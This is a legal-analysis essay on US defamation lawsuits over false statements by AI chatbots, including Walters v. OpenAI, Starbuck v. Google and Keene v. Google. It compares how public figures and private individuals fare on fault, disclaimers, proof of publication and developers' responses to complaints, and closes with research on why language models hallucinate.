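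Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, each enough to end the case. She held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary as stating facts about Walters. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that the system's information stopped before the date of the lawsuit he was asking about. Cason also found that he hadn't believed the accusation.

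Judge Cason considered negligence as well as actual malice, and Walters failed on both. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have done and that OpenAI hadn't done it. He had no testimony, documents or expert report on either point. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this amounted to strict liability, because a developer could take every care and still have to pay for every mistake.

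Judge Cason classed Walters as a limited-purpose public figure for the embezzlement claim. By his own account, his radio programme drew 1.2 million people for each fifteen-minute segment, and he had built that audience partly by commenting on constitutional rights. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters called no witness to contradict this. Cason, as quoted by AEI, found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false.

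Walters had also conceded under oath that he had lost nothing and wasn't seeking compensation for actual harm. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never made the required request for a retraction. Only presumed damages remained, and his admission rebutted the presumption of harm. Even without that admission, Walters would have needed to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, because Cason treated the accusation as a matter of public concern since it involved a publicly filed lawsuit.

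If Riehl's summary had been about the bookkeeper instead of Walters, with the same sceptical reader, evidence and admission, she too would have lost on all three grounds. As a private individual she would not have had to prove actual malice, but she would have needed proof of negligence, which Walters never collected. Expert testimony that OpenAI had left out a safeguard other developers used might have saved her case, but it would have helped Walters much less because he had to prove actual malice.

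Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the suit so weak that the ruling offers limited insight. He noted that Cason measured OpenAI against industry practice. A company of OpenAI's size more or less sets that practice, so this test may be easier for the largest developer to pass than for a small one. He also took the ruling to imply that efforts to reduce hallucination rule out actual malice. As a general rule, that would be too generous to developers, because such efforts show that a company wants its system to be accurate but don't show what its staff believed about a particular sentence after being told it was false. Cason didn't have to address that situation, because nobody at OpenAI had heard of the accusation when Riehl read it.

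Haynes Boone notes that *Walters* leaves open whether a court would rule differently if many people had received the output, if they had believed or repeated it, if the victim had complained to the company, or if the victim could tie a real loss to it. Each of the later lawsuits has at least one of these features.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled four months later and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether he was a public figure or whether Meta was at fault. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware, seeking $15 million.

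His complaint lists 22 outputs, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Many accused him of sexual assault. Four again placed him at the Capitol riot, others gave him a criminal record and an abused ex-wife who doesn't exist, and the last stated that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google doesn't contend that any of it is true.

The two sides agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion to dismiss, that Starbuck is a public figure, so the standard that applied to him was not in dispute. Google objected that he had not adequately alleged that anyone read the statements, that they harmed him, or that Google acted with actual malice. The Delaware Superior Court rejected all three objections on July 24, 2026. The ruling was narrow. Google had assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Judge Adams relied on settled libel law and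 Delaware's lenient rules for complaints, without ruling on the new questions that AI raises.

At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google argued repeatedly that a public figure must support his claim of actual malice with clear and convincing evidence from the start. Adams answered that this standard applies to proof after discovery, and that a Delaware plaintiff may allege malice in general terms. Volokh and Bambauer discuss Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules in *Can AI Libel You?*

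Starbuck's main evidence of actual malice is that he had warned Google. Two letters reached its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. Neither side gave the judge copies, so the court didn't know which falsehoods the letters described. Google said that the complaint should have set out the letters' contents, and that letters to lawyers don't show what the people in charge of the AI knew. The second point relies on *Sullivan*, under which only the knowledge of the people responsible for the publication counts.

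Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same 22 claims, that they reached the people who police the system's outputs, and that those people could have fixed the problem and did nothing. The judge also wouldn't assume that Google's lawyers have no part in that work, since running such a system is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck's posts on X in 2023 and 2024 might also have some value as evidence. Although they concerned Bard, an older chatbot that Google later combined with its present one, Gemini, the judge thought the two might share a flawed design.

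Starbuck's fame may finally hurt his case because of what those letters said. Google could not learn from a letter about an invented sexual assault that its system would invent a shooting in October. Starbuck can argue that Google knew its system kept accusing him of crimes and was reckless to leave it alone. Google can answer that it knew only of a general tendency, which is close to what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT when Walters sued. A private individual with the same two letters could argue more simply that any reasonable company would by then have stopped its system from accusing that person of any crime.

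Starbuck's other evidence is an answer from Google's own AI. When someone asked about its treatment of him, the AI described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google said that manipulative prompting had produced the answer. Judge Adams held that the court couldn't assume this at that stage, or rule out that the tool can examine its own design and had reported it correctly. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let it stand until discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the theory as a test of how a plaintiff might prove actual malice against an AI company.

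The chatbot's supposed admissions are the weakest part of Starbuck's case. A language model produces statements about its own design the same way it produces statements about him, and he complains that those are unreliable. On the day Starbuck sued, Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the admissions were "red herrings", because an AI system's remarks are not evidence of the facts. He thought the other allegations more promising, particularly the claim that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and let them continue. A jury can decide whether that is true from emails and employees' testimony, without trusting the chatbot.

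Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence about what Riehl knew and what warnings he saw, while Adams had only a complaint. Delaware law, unlike Georgia's test, doesn't require that the reader believed the accusation. To show fault, Walters pointed to OpenAI's general awareness that its system hallucinates, while Starbuck alleges specific warnings and a deliberate design.

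Starbuck still has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that particular people at Google knew the outputs were false or were reckless about whether they were. He also has to show that someone else received them. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google told the court he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements, and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". If discovery shows that most of the 22 outputs appeared only on his screen, he may lose his claims over those outputs before a jury considers what Google knew.

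### Keene v. Google

Keene's case is in federal court in Chicago, where the standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is somewhat higher than in Delaware. A claim must be plausible, meaning more than possible but not necessarily probable.

He is an author and television producer who went from prison to helping the FBI, and Apple TV dramatised his story in the series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, citing a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Later it added that the sentence was for murdering three women. When someone asked about his net worth, the response was that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

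Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. This is unsurprising, because Keene is publicly known for his criminal past and undercover work, and a false report that he is a murderer concerns the same part of his life. He could more easily have argued that he was a private figure if the false claim had been about his medical history.

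The public-figure label may limit Keene's claim only for the first few days. The overviews he is suing over began on May 24, 2025, and he says he first complained on May 27, again four days later, and a third time after June 27. He also says that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error in its AI. Under Volokh's notice rule, Google would probably escape liability for the days before the first complaint, whereas a private individual could still sue over a careless design for that period. But Keene alleges that the falsehoods continued for about seventeen months, so nearly all of the period he is suing over came after his first complaint.

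On October 14, 2026, Keene filed an amended complaint with statements from that summer and autumn. He alleges that in June an overview again described him as imprisoned for life, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. One stated that he was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin.

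The June overview fits the notice theory almost perfectly because it repeats the accusation Keene had complained about more than a year before. The "kingpin" description fits less well, because an employee could have known that Keene wasn't serving a life sentence without knowing how large a drug dealer he had been. If Durkin reads notice narrowly, Keene's claim may shrink to the statements about the life sentence and the murders. Under negligence, he could have argued that a system that had already got his criminal record so badly wrong needed monitoring.

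He is suing for one count of defamation. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint but apparently for $250 million in its closing request. As of mid-October, Google had not responded to the amended complaint.

### Wolf River, Murray and Grybniak

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google could be a better test of the lower standard. The solar company, which has about 200 employees, sued in Minnesota in March 2025 together with some of its officers. Google's AI had described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, and the company says customers ended their contracts after reading this. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) contrasts the company's position with the standard for public figures, and notes that the company can put a figure on the contracts it lost.

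Those contracts matter because of the limits *Gertz* placed on damages. A claim that the attorney general is suing a company is very likely a matter of public concern, so even a private plaintiff couldn't collect presumed damages without proving actual malice. Wolf River may not need presumed damages, because if it can link particular cancellations to the overview, negligence would be enough for it to recover the lost income. Google could still try to show that an existing controversy about solar sales had made Wolf River a public figure, but it couldn't rely on the attention the lawsuit itself attracted.

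Lawyers' published accounts of the case report no ruling on fault or on the company's status. Google moved the case to federal court, and Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026. The judge did so because Google had missed a key deadline, according to Volokh. The parties therefore spent much of the case's first year disputing which court should hear it.

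The suit that looks most like the bookkeeper's is *Murray v. Alphabet*, which reached federal court in May 2026. Murray, a Utah resident, alleges that Google's AI Overview invented accusations of sex crimes against him that appeared nowhere else. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* quotes his account, in which strangers questioned him about the "charges" in shops and petrol stations. His house cleaners' mother barred them from returning, called him a "sex offender" and admitted spreading the label around town. He also says that he lost clients and contracts and may go bankrupt.

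Nothing in this account suggests that Murray was known to the public before the overview appeared, and the accusation itself can't make him a public figure, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in *Hutchinson*. He should therefore have to prove only negligence. He would still need some evidence of what a careful company would have done, which Walters lacked. The most obvious precaution is to check that the pages behind an overview support an accusation before displaying it. Discovery would let Murray's lawyers ask Google's engineers whether such a check was practical.

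Sergii Grybniak has sued both Google and X, alleging that AI outputs described his settlement as a court finding of fraud. His suits were the eighth and ninth such claims in American courts, by Volokh's count on The Volokh Conspiracy. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens that raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. The court left that accusation for trial, and he settled without admitting it and paid a $100,000 penalty. He alleges that the false outputs continued after he told both companies about the mistake.

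Unlike Murray's, his status is an open question, and it could matter more in his case than in any other pending one. The federal enforcement action was a public controversy before any chatbot mentioned it, and a court could decide that selling tokens to the public drew him into it. He would then need to show that his warnings gave Google and X knowledge that the statements were false. The companies could reply that they had reason to think the substance was right, since the commission did believe he had committed fraud. If he is a private individual, he can argue that a careful company would have made its system distinguish an accusation from a court's finding.

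In January 2026 a woman filed a class action against xAI, alleging that Grok made sexualised pictures from photographs she had posted on X. Quinn Emanuel notes that her defamation claim rests on the false impression that she had really posed for the pictures. The case is at an early stage. It does not raise the question of fame, because a stranger can alter photographs of people who aren't famous and haven't said anything in public.

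### What judges have made of disclaimers

Developers want their warnings to end these cases before courts consider fault. OpenAI's terms of use require people to evaluate output for accuracy, and Google points to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". If warnings like these meant that no reasonable person takes a chatbot's answer as fact, public figures and private individuals would both lose at the first step, and their status would be irrelevant. Goldman observes that this would end this type of lawsuit entirely.

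No court has yet given a disclaimer that much power. Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings, but also on Riehl's own experience with false answers, the contradictions in ChatGPT's output, and his decision to check. She had in mind "a reasonable user like Riehl". The builder who asks about a bookkeeper may never have caught a chatbot in a mistake and, unlike Riehl, has no board seat that would make him suspicious.

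Adams was more cautious. Google asked the judge to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, which means accepting their contents without proof. Adams declined because the record didn't show what the warnings said at the time, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In Keene's case, Google argued that its overviews weren't statements of fact because they carried a disclaimer and were starting points for research. Durkin treated even the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact, which was enough for the claim to proceed.

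Under these rulings, a disclaimer is only evidence of what a particular reader understood at the time. That is likely to help OpenAI more than Google. People who open ChatGPT have chosen to use a chatbot, but Google's AI overviews appear above ordinary search results, where the UK Human Rights Blog suggests people trust AI more readily than when they consult it directly. The blog also quotes Volokh's reply to the argument that disclaimers should prevent liability: the law lets people sue over rumour and gossip, even though everybody knows that rumours are often wrong. Volokh has also cited a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users come to trust the models. A disclaimer that was reasonable in 2023 may therefore become weaker evidence each year of what readers believe.

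The effect of warning users that some answers are wrong may depend, on the question of fault, on who sues. When a private individual sues, a clear warning counts as one of the precautions that a reasonable company takes. When a public figure sues over an answer that nobody has complained about, the warning adds little to the company's defense, because the plaintiff already has trouble showing that anyone knew the answer was false. After a complaint, the warning should add little in either case, because the company then has reason to believe that this particular answer is wrong. Adams pointed out that Google had cited no ruling on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood, and no American decision so far has settled that question.

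### Proving that somebody read it

Every defamation plaintiff, whether a senator or a private individual, must prove publication by showing who read the answer. This requirement has affected outcomes as much as fault has. In Walters v. OpenAI, Walters knew exactly who had read the answer, and that reader's testimony helped defeat his claim.

Starbuck first cited an answer from Google's AI, given when someone asked, that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to trust the system only when it helped him. Adams allowed the number on the same reasoning as the supposed admission, because it was at least possible that the system tracks its users and had counted correctly. Adams then inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 statements. Starbuck also says that his children and colleagues saw them, and that two strangers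 asked him in person about things Google's AI had produced.

Google wanted the names of readers and the circumstances in which they read the statements. Adams thought these details would be impossible to provide in any case of mass publication, and cited a ruling that courts presume somebody has read an article in a periodical with an established circulation. The comparison with periodicals is limited, because every copy of a magazine carries the same words, whereas a chatbot may accuse Starbuck of assault in one conversation and theft in the next, or make no accusation at all. Even with an accurate count of people who saw something false about him, a jury wouldn't know how many saw the claim about the shooting. He will probably need Google's records, or witnesses. His lawyer told the judge that finding the two strangers was "probably our problem at that stage", meaning discovery.

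Keene's amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar results. Wolf River has its former customers, and Murray has clients, relatives, a partner's family and his cleaners' mother. The less famous plaintiffs therefore appear to have better evidence of readers than Starbuck does. But a private individual usually learns about a false answer only when somebody confronts her with it, so those who consult a lawyer have usually already found a reader. A bookkeeper who never learns that a builder hired someone else because of a false answer doesn't appear in any court's files, and no ruling can show how many people are in her position.

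### How far the cases go

Volokh had counted nine claims by the time Grybniak sued, and several of them will never produce a useful ruling. Meta settled one, and a court sent another, brought against Microsoft by a man whom Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, to private arbitration. That leaves three decisions by trial judges, which no other court has to follow. Of those judges, only Cason had evidence to consider. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and no ruling in these cases has awarded any since.

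The rulings support a few modest conclusions. In one Georgia judge's view, a developer isn't negligent merely because it knows its system makes mistakes. A public figure who says he complained can reach discovery, which is expensive for the company and may be enough to produce a settlement. Plaintiffs with the easier standard aren't getting quick results, since Wolf River has waited longer than Starbuck and achieved less.

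Courts have not yet faced the hardest cases, in which the two standards lead to different results. That happens when a false answer does real damage before anyone has complained and the plaintiff has good evidence that the developer skipped a sensible precaution. Walters had neither the damage nor the evidence, and both Starbuck and Keene rely mainly on warnings they had already given. Murray and Wolf River come closest, and both appear to be private. To compare the standards, a court would also need a case brought by a public figure who had losses like Murray's and had not warned the developer. Under current law, that plaintiff would probably lose. If Murray won on similar facts, his would be the first case in which the plaintiff's status had clearly decided the outcome.

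The position in December 2026, as far as published accounts show, is as follows.

| Case | Plaintiff's status | Standard of fault | Stage | What decided the latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Limited-purpose public figure, by the judge's ruling | Actual malice; the judge found no negligence either | Lost at summary judgment, May 2025 | A reader who didn't believe the answer, no evidence of fault and no loss |
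| *Starbuck v. Meta* | No ruling | None applied | Settled, August 2025 | Agreement between the parties |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Public figure, by agreement for the motion to dismiss | Actual malice, with clear and convincing proof required later | Going to discovery after the ruling of July 2026 | Alleged warnings, the AI's supposed admission and lenient pleading rules |
| *Keene v. Google* | Limited public figure | Actual malice | Amended complaint, October 2026 | Partly a factual dispute over whether a disclaimer appeared |
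| Wolf River Electric (*LTL LED v. Google*) | No ruling; probably private | Probably negligence | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 | Google's missed deadline, which settled only where the case belongs |
| *Murray v. Alphabet* | No ruling; apparently private | Probably negligence | In federal court since May 2026 | No ruling on the claim yet |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | No ruling; open to dispute | Depends on his status | Filed in 2026 | No ruling on the claims yet |

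## Can public figures answer an AI system's falsehoods better than private individuals?

The Supreme Court's two standards rest partly on the ideas that public figures can answer a lie more effectively and that most of them chose to be exposed to it. Powell was writing about newspapers and broadcasters when he set out these ideas in *Gertz*. Anyone could see their mistakes, but a chatbot's mistake may appear on only one person's screen.

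### Answering words that only one person saw

If a newspaper wrongly reports that a senator has a fraud conviction, his staff will probably see the story that morning. They can send a denial to that paper and its rivals, which reach many of the people who saw the story. When a chatbot tells a student about the same invented conviction, the senator doesn't know about it.

Victims have mostly found out about the falsehoods by luck. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT had accused him of bribery in a case where he was the whistleblower, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, heard about the accusation against him from Volokh, who was testing ChatGPT with questions about real people. *Can AI be sued for defamation?*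 (CJR, 2024) reports that those tests produced false harassment accusations against several law professors.

Robby Starbuck learned of one falsehood from a woman who asked if she could put an "embarrassing question" to him. Her mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes, and one member had found a Google AI biography of him that mentioned assault allegations. According to his complaint in the Delaware Superior Court, he told her the allegations were false and showed her on his phone that other companies' AI systems did not produce them. A better reply is hard to imagine, but he could make it only because she had approached him. Murray, who seems to have had no public profile, had similar encounters with strangers in Utah shops.

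A senator who calls a press conference can reach far more people than a bookkeeper can. But if one student has read an AI system's false claim that the senator was convicted of fraud, a televised denial mostly informs people who had never heard it. The bookkeeper may need to reach only the builder who was about to hire her, and she could do that with a phone call. But she doesn't know that he asked about her, and the senator doesn't know that the student asked either. The search records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep would help both of them.

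The falsehood may also change from one conversation to the next. Many of Starbuck's examples come from Gemma, a family of models that Google lets developers download and build into their own products. He alleges that on August 14, 2025, Gemma named two women who had supposedly accused him in answer to one question, and a third in answer to another. None of the three exists, and a denial of one version would not have covered the others. A correction inside the conversation didn't last either. When someone pressed for the truth, Gemma produced an answer stating that it had fabricated the claim of sexual abuse, but the same answer described complaints of workplace mistreatment by the invented women, and further accusations of sexual assault followed that day.

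Research on news suggests that replies do limited good even when the falsehood is public. In experiments for *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson showed people a damaging claim about a political candidate and then a correction. The correction persuaded them, but they still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (2018), by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, compared a survey with the web traffic of the people who answered it and found that fact-checks almost never reached those who had read the false stories. Both studies concern politics and predate chatbots. Replying should be even harder when a chatbot gives the falsehood in a private answer, because no fact-checker has seen it.

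Replying is more complicated when chatbots search the web, because they can find the victim's reply. ChatGPT had accused Turley of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. He answered with a column in USA Today in April 2023. Within days, the Washington Post reported that Microsoft's Bing had repeated the accusation and listed his column among its sources. Web search can also help, as it seems to have done for Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had called a murderer.

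James Keene had already told his story in a memoir and a television series, to a larger audience than most public figures reach. Each of the false AI Overviews linked to the Wikipedia article it had misreported. In the ruling reproduced in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Judge Durkin observed that many ordinary users would have no reason to follow the link. So linking to a correct account did not protect Keene from the false summaries.

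### Reaching the public and reaching the developer

Powell treated access to the media as the power to reply. For someone a chatbot has made false statements about, being able to get the developer to prevent further false answers matters at least as much. Reasonably clear records exist for six people or businesses that have tried.

| Who complained | Route | First response | Whether the falsehood returned |
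|---|---|---|---|
| Robby Starbuck | Posts to Google's executives, December 2023 and February 2024; lawyers' letters, July and August 2025 | Same day, from an employee | He alleges new accusations up to October 2025 |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn | Letter to Google's chief executive, October 2025 | About a day | No known repeat, but copies of the model remain in use |
| Brian Hood | Press coverage and a threat to sue, 2023 | Date unknown | Gone from ChatGPT 4.0 by February 2024 |
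| Jonathan Turley | Newspaper column, April 2023 | Unknown | Bing repeated it within days |
| James Keene | Three complaints to Google, May to June 2025 | An apology after each, by his account | He alleges repeats in June 2025 and June 2026 |
| Munich publishers | Formal warning, then Google's online form, February 2026 | A note that they had used the wrong address, then a request for more information after 22 days | Yes, eight days after the warning |

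Starbuck's fame quickly got him a contact at Google. On December 13, 2023, he learned that the company's chatbot, Bard, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He posted about it on X, tagging Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who knew two engineers working on Bard, wrote to him that day, and he emailed her the details. When he posted again in February 2024, he tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on Bard, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg, who had resigned the day before, wrote to him: "Sorry I couldn't help you with this, Robby. I tried."

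His lawyers' letters didn't help either. By his account, the first of the 22 outputs he is suing over appeared two days after the second letter. According to the aggregator Particle News, Google has said that most of his examples came from Bard errors it addressed in 2023 and that it couldn't reproduce many of the prompts in its consumer products. PPC Land quotes a spokesman as saying that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

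The claim about 2023 is hard to reconcile with the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. It may still be partly right, because the story about Spencer isn't among them. Google could have removed that falsehood while its newer systems produced others, although Starbuck also mentions, without details, false claims about ties to extremists. If Google did remove it, a complaint can get a falsehood taken down and still leave the person no better off.

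Senator Marsha Blackburn got a much quicker result when she complained about the same family of models. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in October 2025, she raised Starbuck's lawsuit with Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, who said the company was working hard to reduce hallucinations. She then found that when asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign. No one had made such an accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. She wrote to Pichai, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The radio station WTMA dates her letter to Thursday and the removal to Friday night, but Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, quoting Ars Technica, says she published the letter on Friday, only hours before the removal.

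Starbuck had complained about Google's AI for almost two years, and had sued the company nine days before it withdrew Gemma from the site. The suit may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a senator who has just questioned a company's executive in public has a kind of access that very few public figures have, and that an activist with a large following doesn't.

Even Blackburn got less than she asked for. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool, but didn't address the specifics of her letter and kept the models available to developers. She wrote again three weeks later, complaining mainly that developers had already put the model into hundreds of other applications, so removing it from one website left the false accusation in circulation (quoted in *Blackburn Holds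 Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025, also from her office). This seriously limits any reply to an open model, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded.

She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, didn't invent the accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent it. One answer from a different system doesn't prove that, but such a comparison could help a private individual prove negligence.

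Hood's case is the best evidence for Powell's view. Wilding (2024), who co-directs a media research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, thought the attention Hood drew to ChatGPT's errors had partly repaired his reputation and may have hurt OpenAI's more. More people have probably now read that Hood was the whistleblower than saw the false answer. But hardly anyone outside his district knew him before April 2023. Reporters around the world covered him because he was threatening the first defamation suit over ChatGPT, and the next mayor with the same complaint won't have that advantage.

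Publicity also didn't give Hood the money to pursue a lawsuit. He told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that cost was a huge factor in dropping the case, which would have taken tens of thousands of dollars he didn't have. Wilding adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that the answer had reached anyone beyond the first user, or enough people to justify substantial damages. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when its answer would have included Hood's name or Turley's. That kept the accusations from returning, but it also stopped people from asking about a local politician at all.

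Google apologized to Keene, but its overviews later repeated the false claim about a life sentence. The first three overviews he complained of answered a search for his net worth. The fourth, in June 2025, answered a search asking whether he was still alive, and it placed him in prison in Butner. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that another overview repeated this a year later. Google may have corrected only the answer to the net worth search, which would explain why the claim reappeared in answer to a different search, but nothing public shows what it changed.

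The Munich publishers were neither famous nor public officials. Their warning and web form achieved little, but they had a court order within four months of first writing to Google, while Starbuck is still in discovery nearly three years after his first post. German law, which doesn't require proof of fault for such an order, helped them more than publicity has helped him. After the judgment, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews were accurate, according to Security Management, but even if so, that doesn't help the businesses described in the inaccurate ones.

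These histories come from people who sued or went to the press. Someone whose complaint a developer resolved in a day had no reason to do either, so the record probably makes developers look less responsive than they are. It also leaves out people who complained, got nowhere and gave up. Nobody can say which group is larger without company figures on how many complaints they receive, how quickly they act and how often the falsehood comes back.

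Public figures do have one practical advantage that Powell didn't consider. A senator's office can ask the main chatbots about him every week and complain when something is wrong, while the bookkeeper has probably never thought of doing so. These checks will miss some falsehoods, because a chatbot can answer accurately one day and falsely the next. A developer could remove most of the remaining difference by running a complaints service that responds as quickly and as well to the bookkeeper as to the senator, though he would still have better access to the press.

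The argument that public figures can reply more effectively therefore divides people differently than the law does. It describes a powerful senator reasonably well, but not the bookkeeper who campaigns against a stadium. She can probably get the local paper to print her denial, but she can't find the people who read the chatbot's false claim, and no executive at the developer knows her name.

### What public figures signed up for

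The argument that public figures chose their exposure still partly holds. People ask chatbots about a senator's voting record, donors and business interests because he sought and holds office, and some of the answers will be wrong. When he ran, he could expect errors such as a false answer about how he voted on a bill.

It is harder to say that the senator accepted an invented crime. Powell had in mind writers who take an interest in a public figure because of something he has done and then get it wrong. The chatbot invented the senator's fraud conviction in the same way as the bookkeeper's, and nothing in his career prompted it. His office affected how many people asked the question. A defender of the rule could say that this is exposure too, and that politicians accept being talked about by whatever means people come to use. But even if the senator accepted that more people would get wrong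 answers about him, it doesn't follow that he accepted a system that invents crimes for people at random.

For Starbuck, the answer depends on the accusation. He is known for political campaigning, so false claims that he took part in the Capitol riot are close to the subject on which he sought attention, but the claim that he shot a man over a parking space in 2002 is not. If a court later treated him as public only on the subjects he campaigns about, he might need to prove only negligence for the shooting claim. Google could respond that he ran for Congress in 2022 and that a criminal record bears on any candidate's fitness for office.

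Keene's fame seems to have contributed to the error. His memoir describes how he went into prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence in Butner. Google's system apparently attributed Hall's sentence and prison to Keene, and their names appear together because Keene's story is about both of them. By telling it, he took the risk that other people would retell it badly. But he published the memoir long before AI Overviews existed, and few human readers would confuse the informant with the prisoner he informed on.

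The exposure argument is weakest for people known for a single event. Old news reports mentioned Hood alongside bribery because he had reported it to the authorities and journalists, and the Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage. Even if he had never gone into politics, an American court might have treated him as a limited-purpose public figure, since he took the story to the press. He would then have had to meet the harder standard to win a claim against a company whose chatbot called him a criminal, because he had helped expose the crime.

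American law protects many people in this position. In 1958 Ilya Wolston ignored a summons from a grand jury investigating Soviet spies, and newspapers covered him for a few weeks. A book published in 1974 wrongly listed him as a Soviet agent. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979), the Supreme Court held that he was a private individual because he had not sought the attention or tried to influence anyone's opinion about spying. But in 1985 a federal appeals court in Washington required an air traffic controller to prove actual malice over a magazine's account of an airliner crash near Dulles Airport that happened while he was on duty. The judges accepted that he had never sought attention but still treated him as a public figure on the subject of the crash.

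*Wolston* also left open whether a public figure can become private again once people have forgotten him. Two justices thought the sixteen years between the summons and the book were enough for that. Courts have rarely had to decide the question because newspapers seldom have reason to write about a forgotten witness, but a chatbot will produce an answer about one whenever a neighbour or an employer types in the name.

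## Where the harm from false outputs falls

An AI's false claim that a senator was convicted of fraud can reach thousands of people, while the same claim about a bookkeeper may reach one. Reach alone doesn't determine who is harmed more. The expected harm to a person is the product of four quantities: the number of queries that produce answers about them, the chance that an answer contains a damaging falsehood, the share of readers who believe it, and the loss each believer causes. Fame raises the number of queries but may lower the other three. There are also far more bookkeepers than senators, so the group with the greater total harm may not be the one whose members are harmed more on average.

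### How many people ask

Only developers have the records that would show how often people ask about a particular name. Outside researchers use proxies for fame, such as views of a person's Wikipedia page. A private individual such as a bookkeeper usually has no page, so these proxies can't show how often people ask about her.

People who ask an AI system about a private individual usually have a practical reason. They may be about to hire her, rent her a flat or go on a date with her. Many people who ask about a senator are only curious or are writing an essay.

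Counting searches for a name would also miss some of the risk. ChatGPT made false claims about Mark Walters when Riehl asked it about a lawsuit, and about Jonathan Turley when Volokh asked it for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. People who belong to a recognisable category, such as professors or radio hosts, can therefore appear in answers to questions that don't mention them.

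### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to make it more helpful and accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

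Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen errors. A base model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

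error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text for statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, the model's minimum error rate is about twice the sorting error.

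How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough words can recognise a misspelling it hasn't seen before. But a model can't work out a person's birthday if it hasn't seen it, because birthdays follow no pattern.

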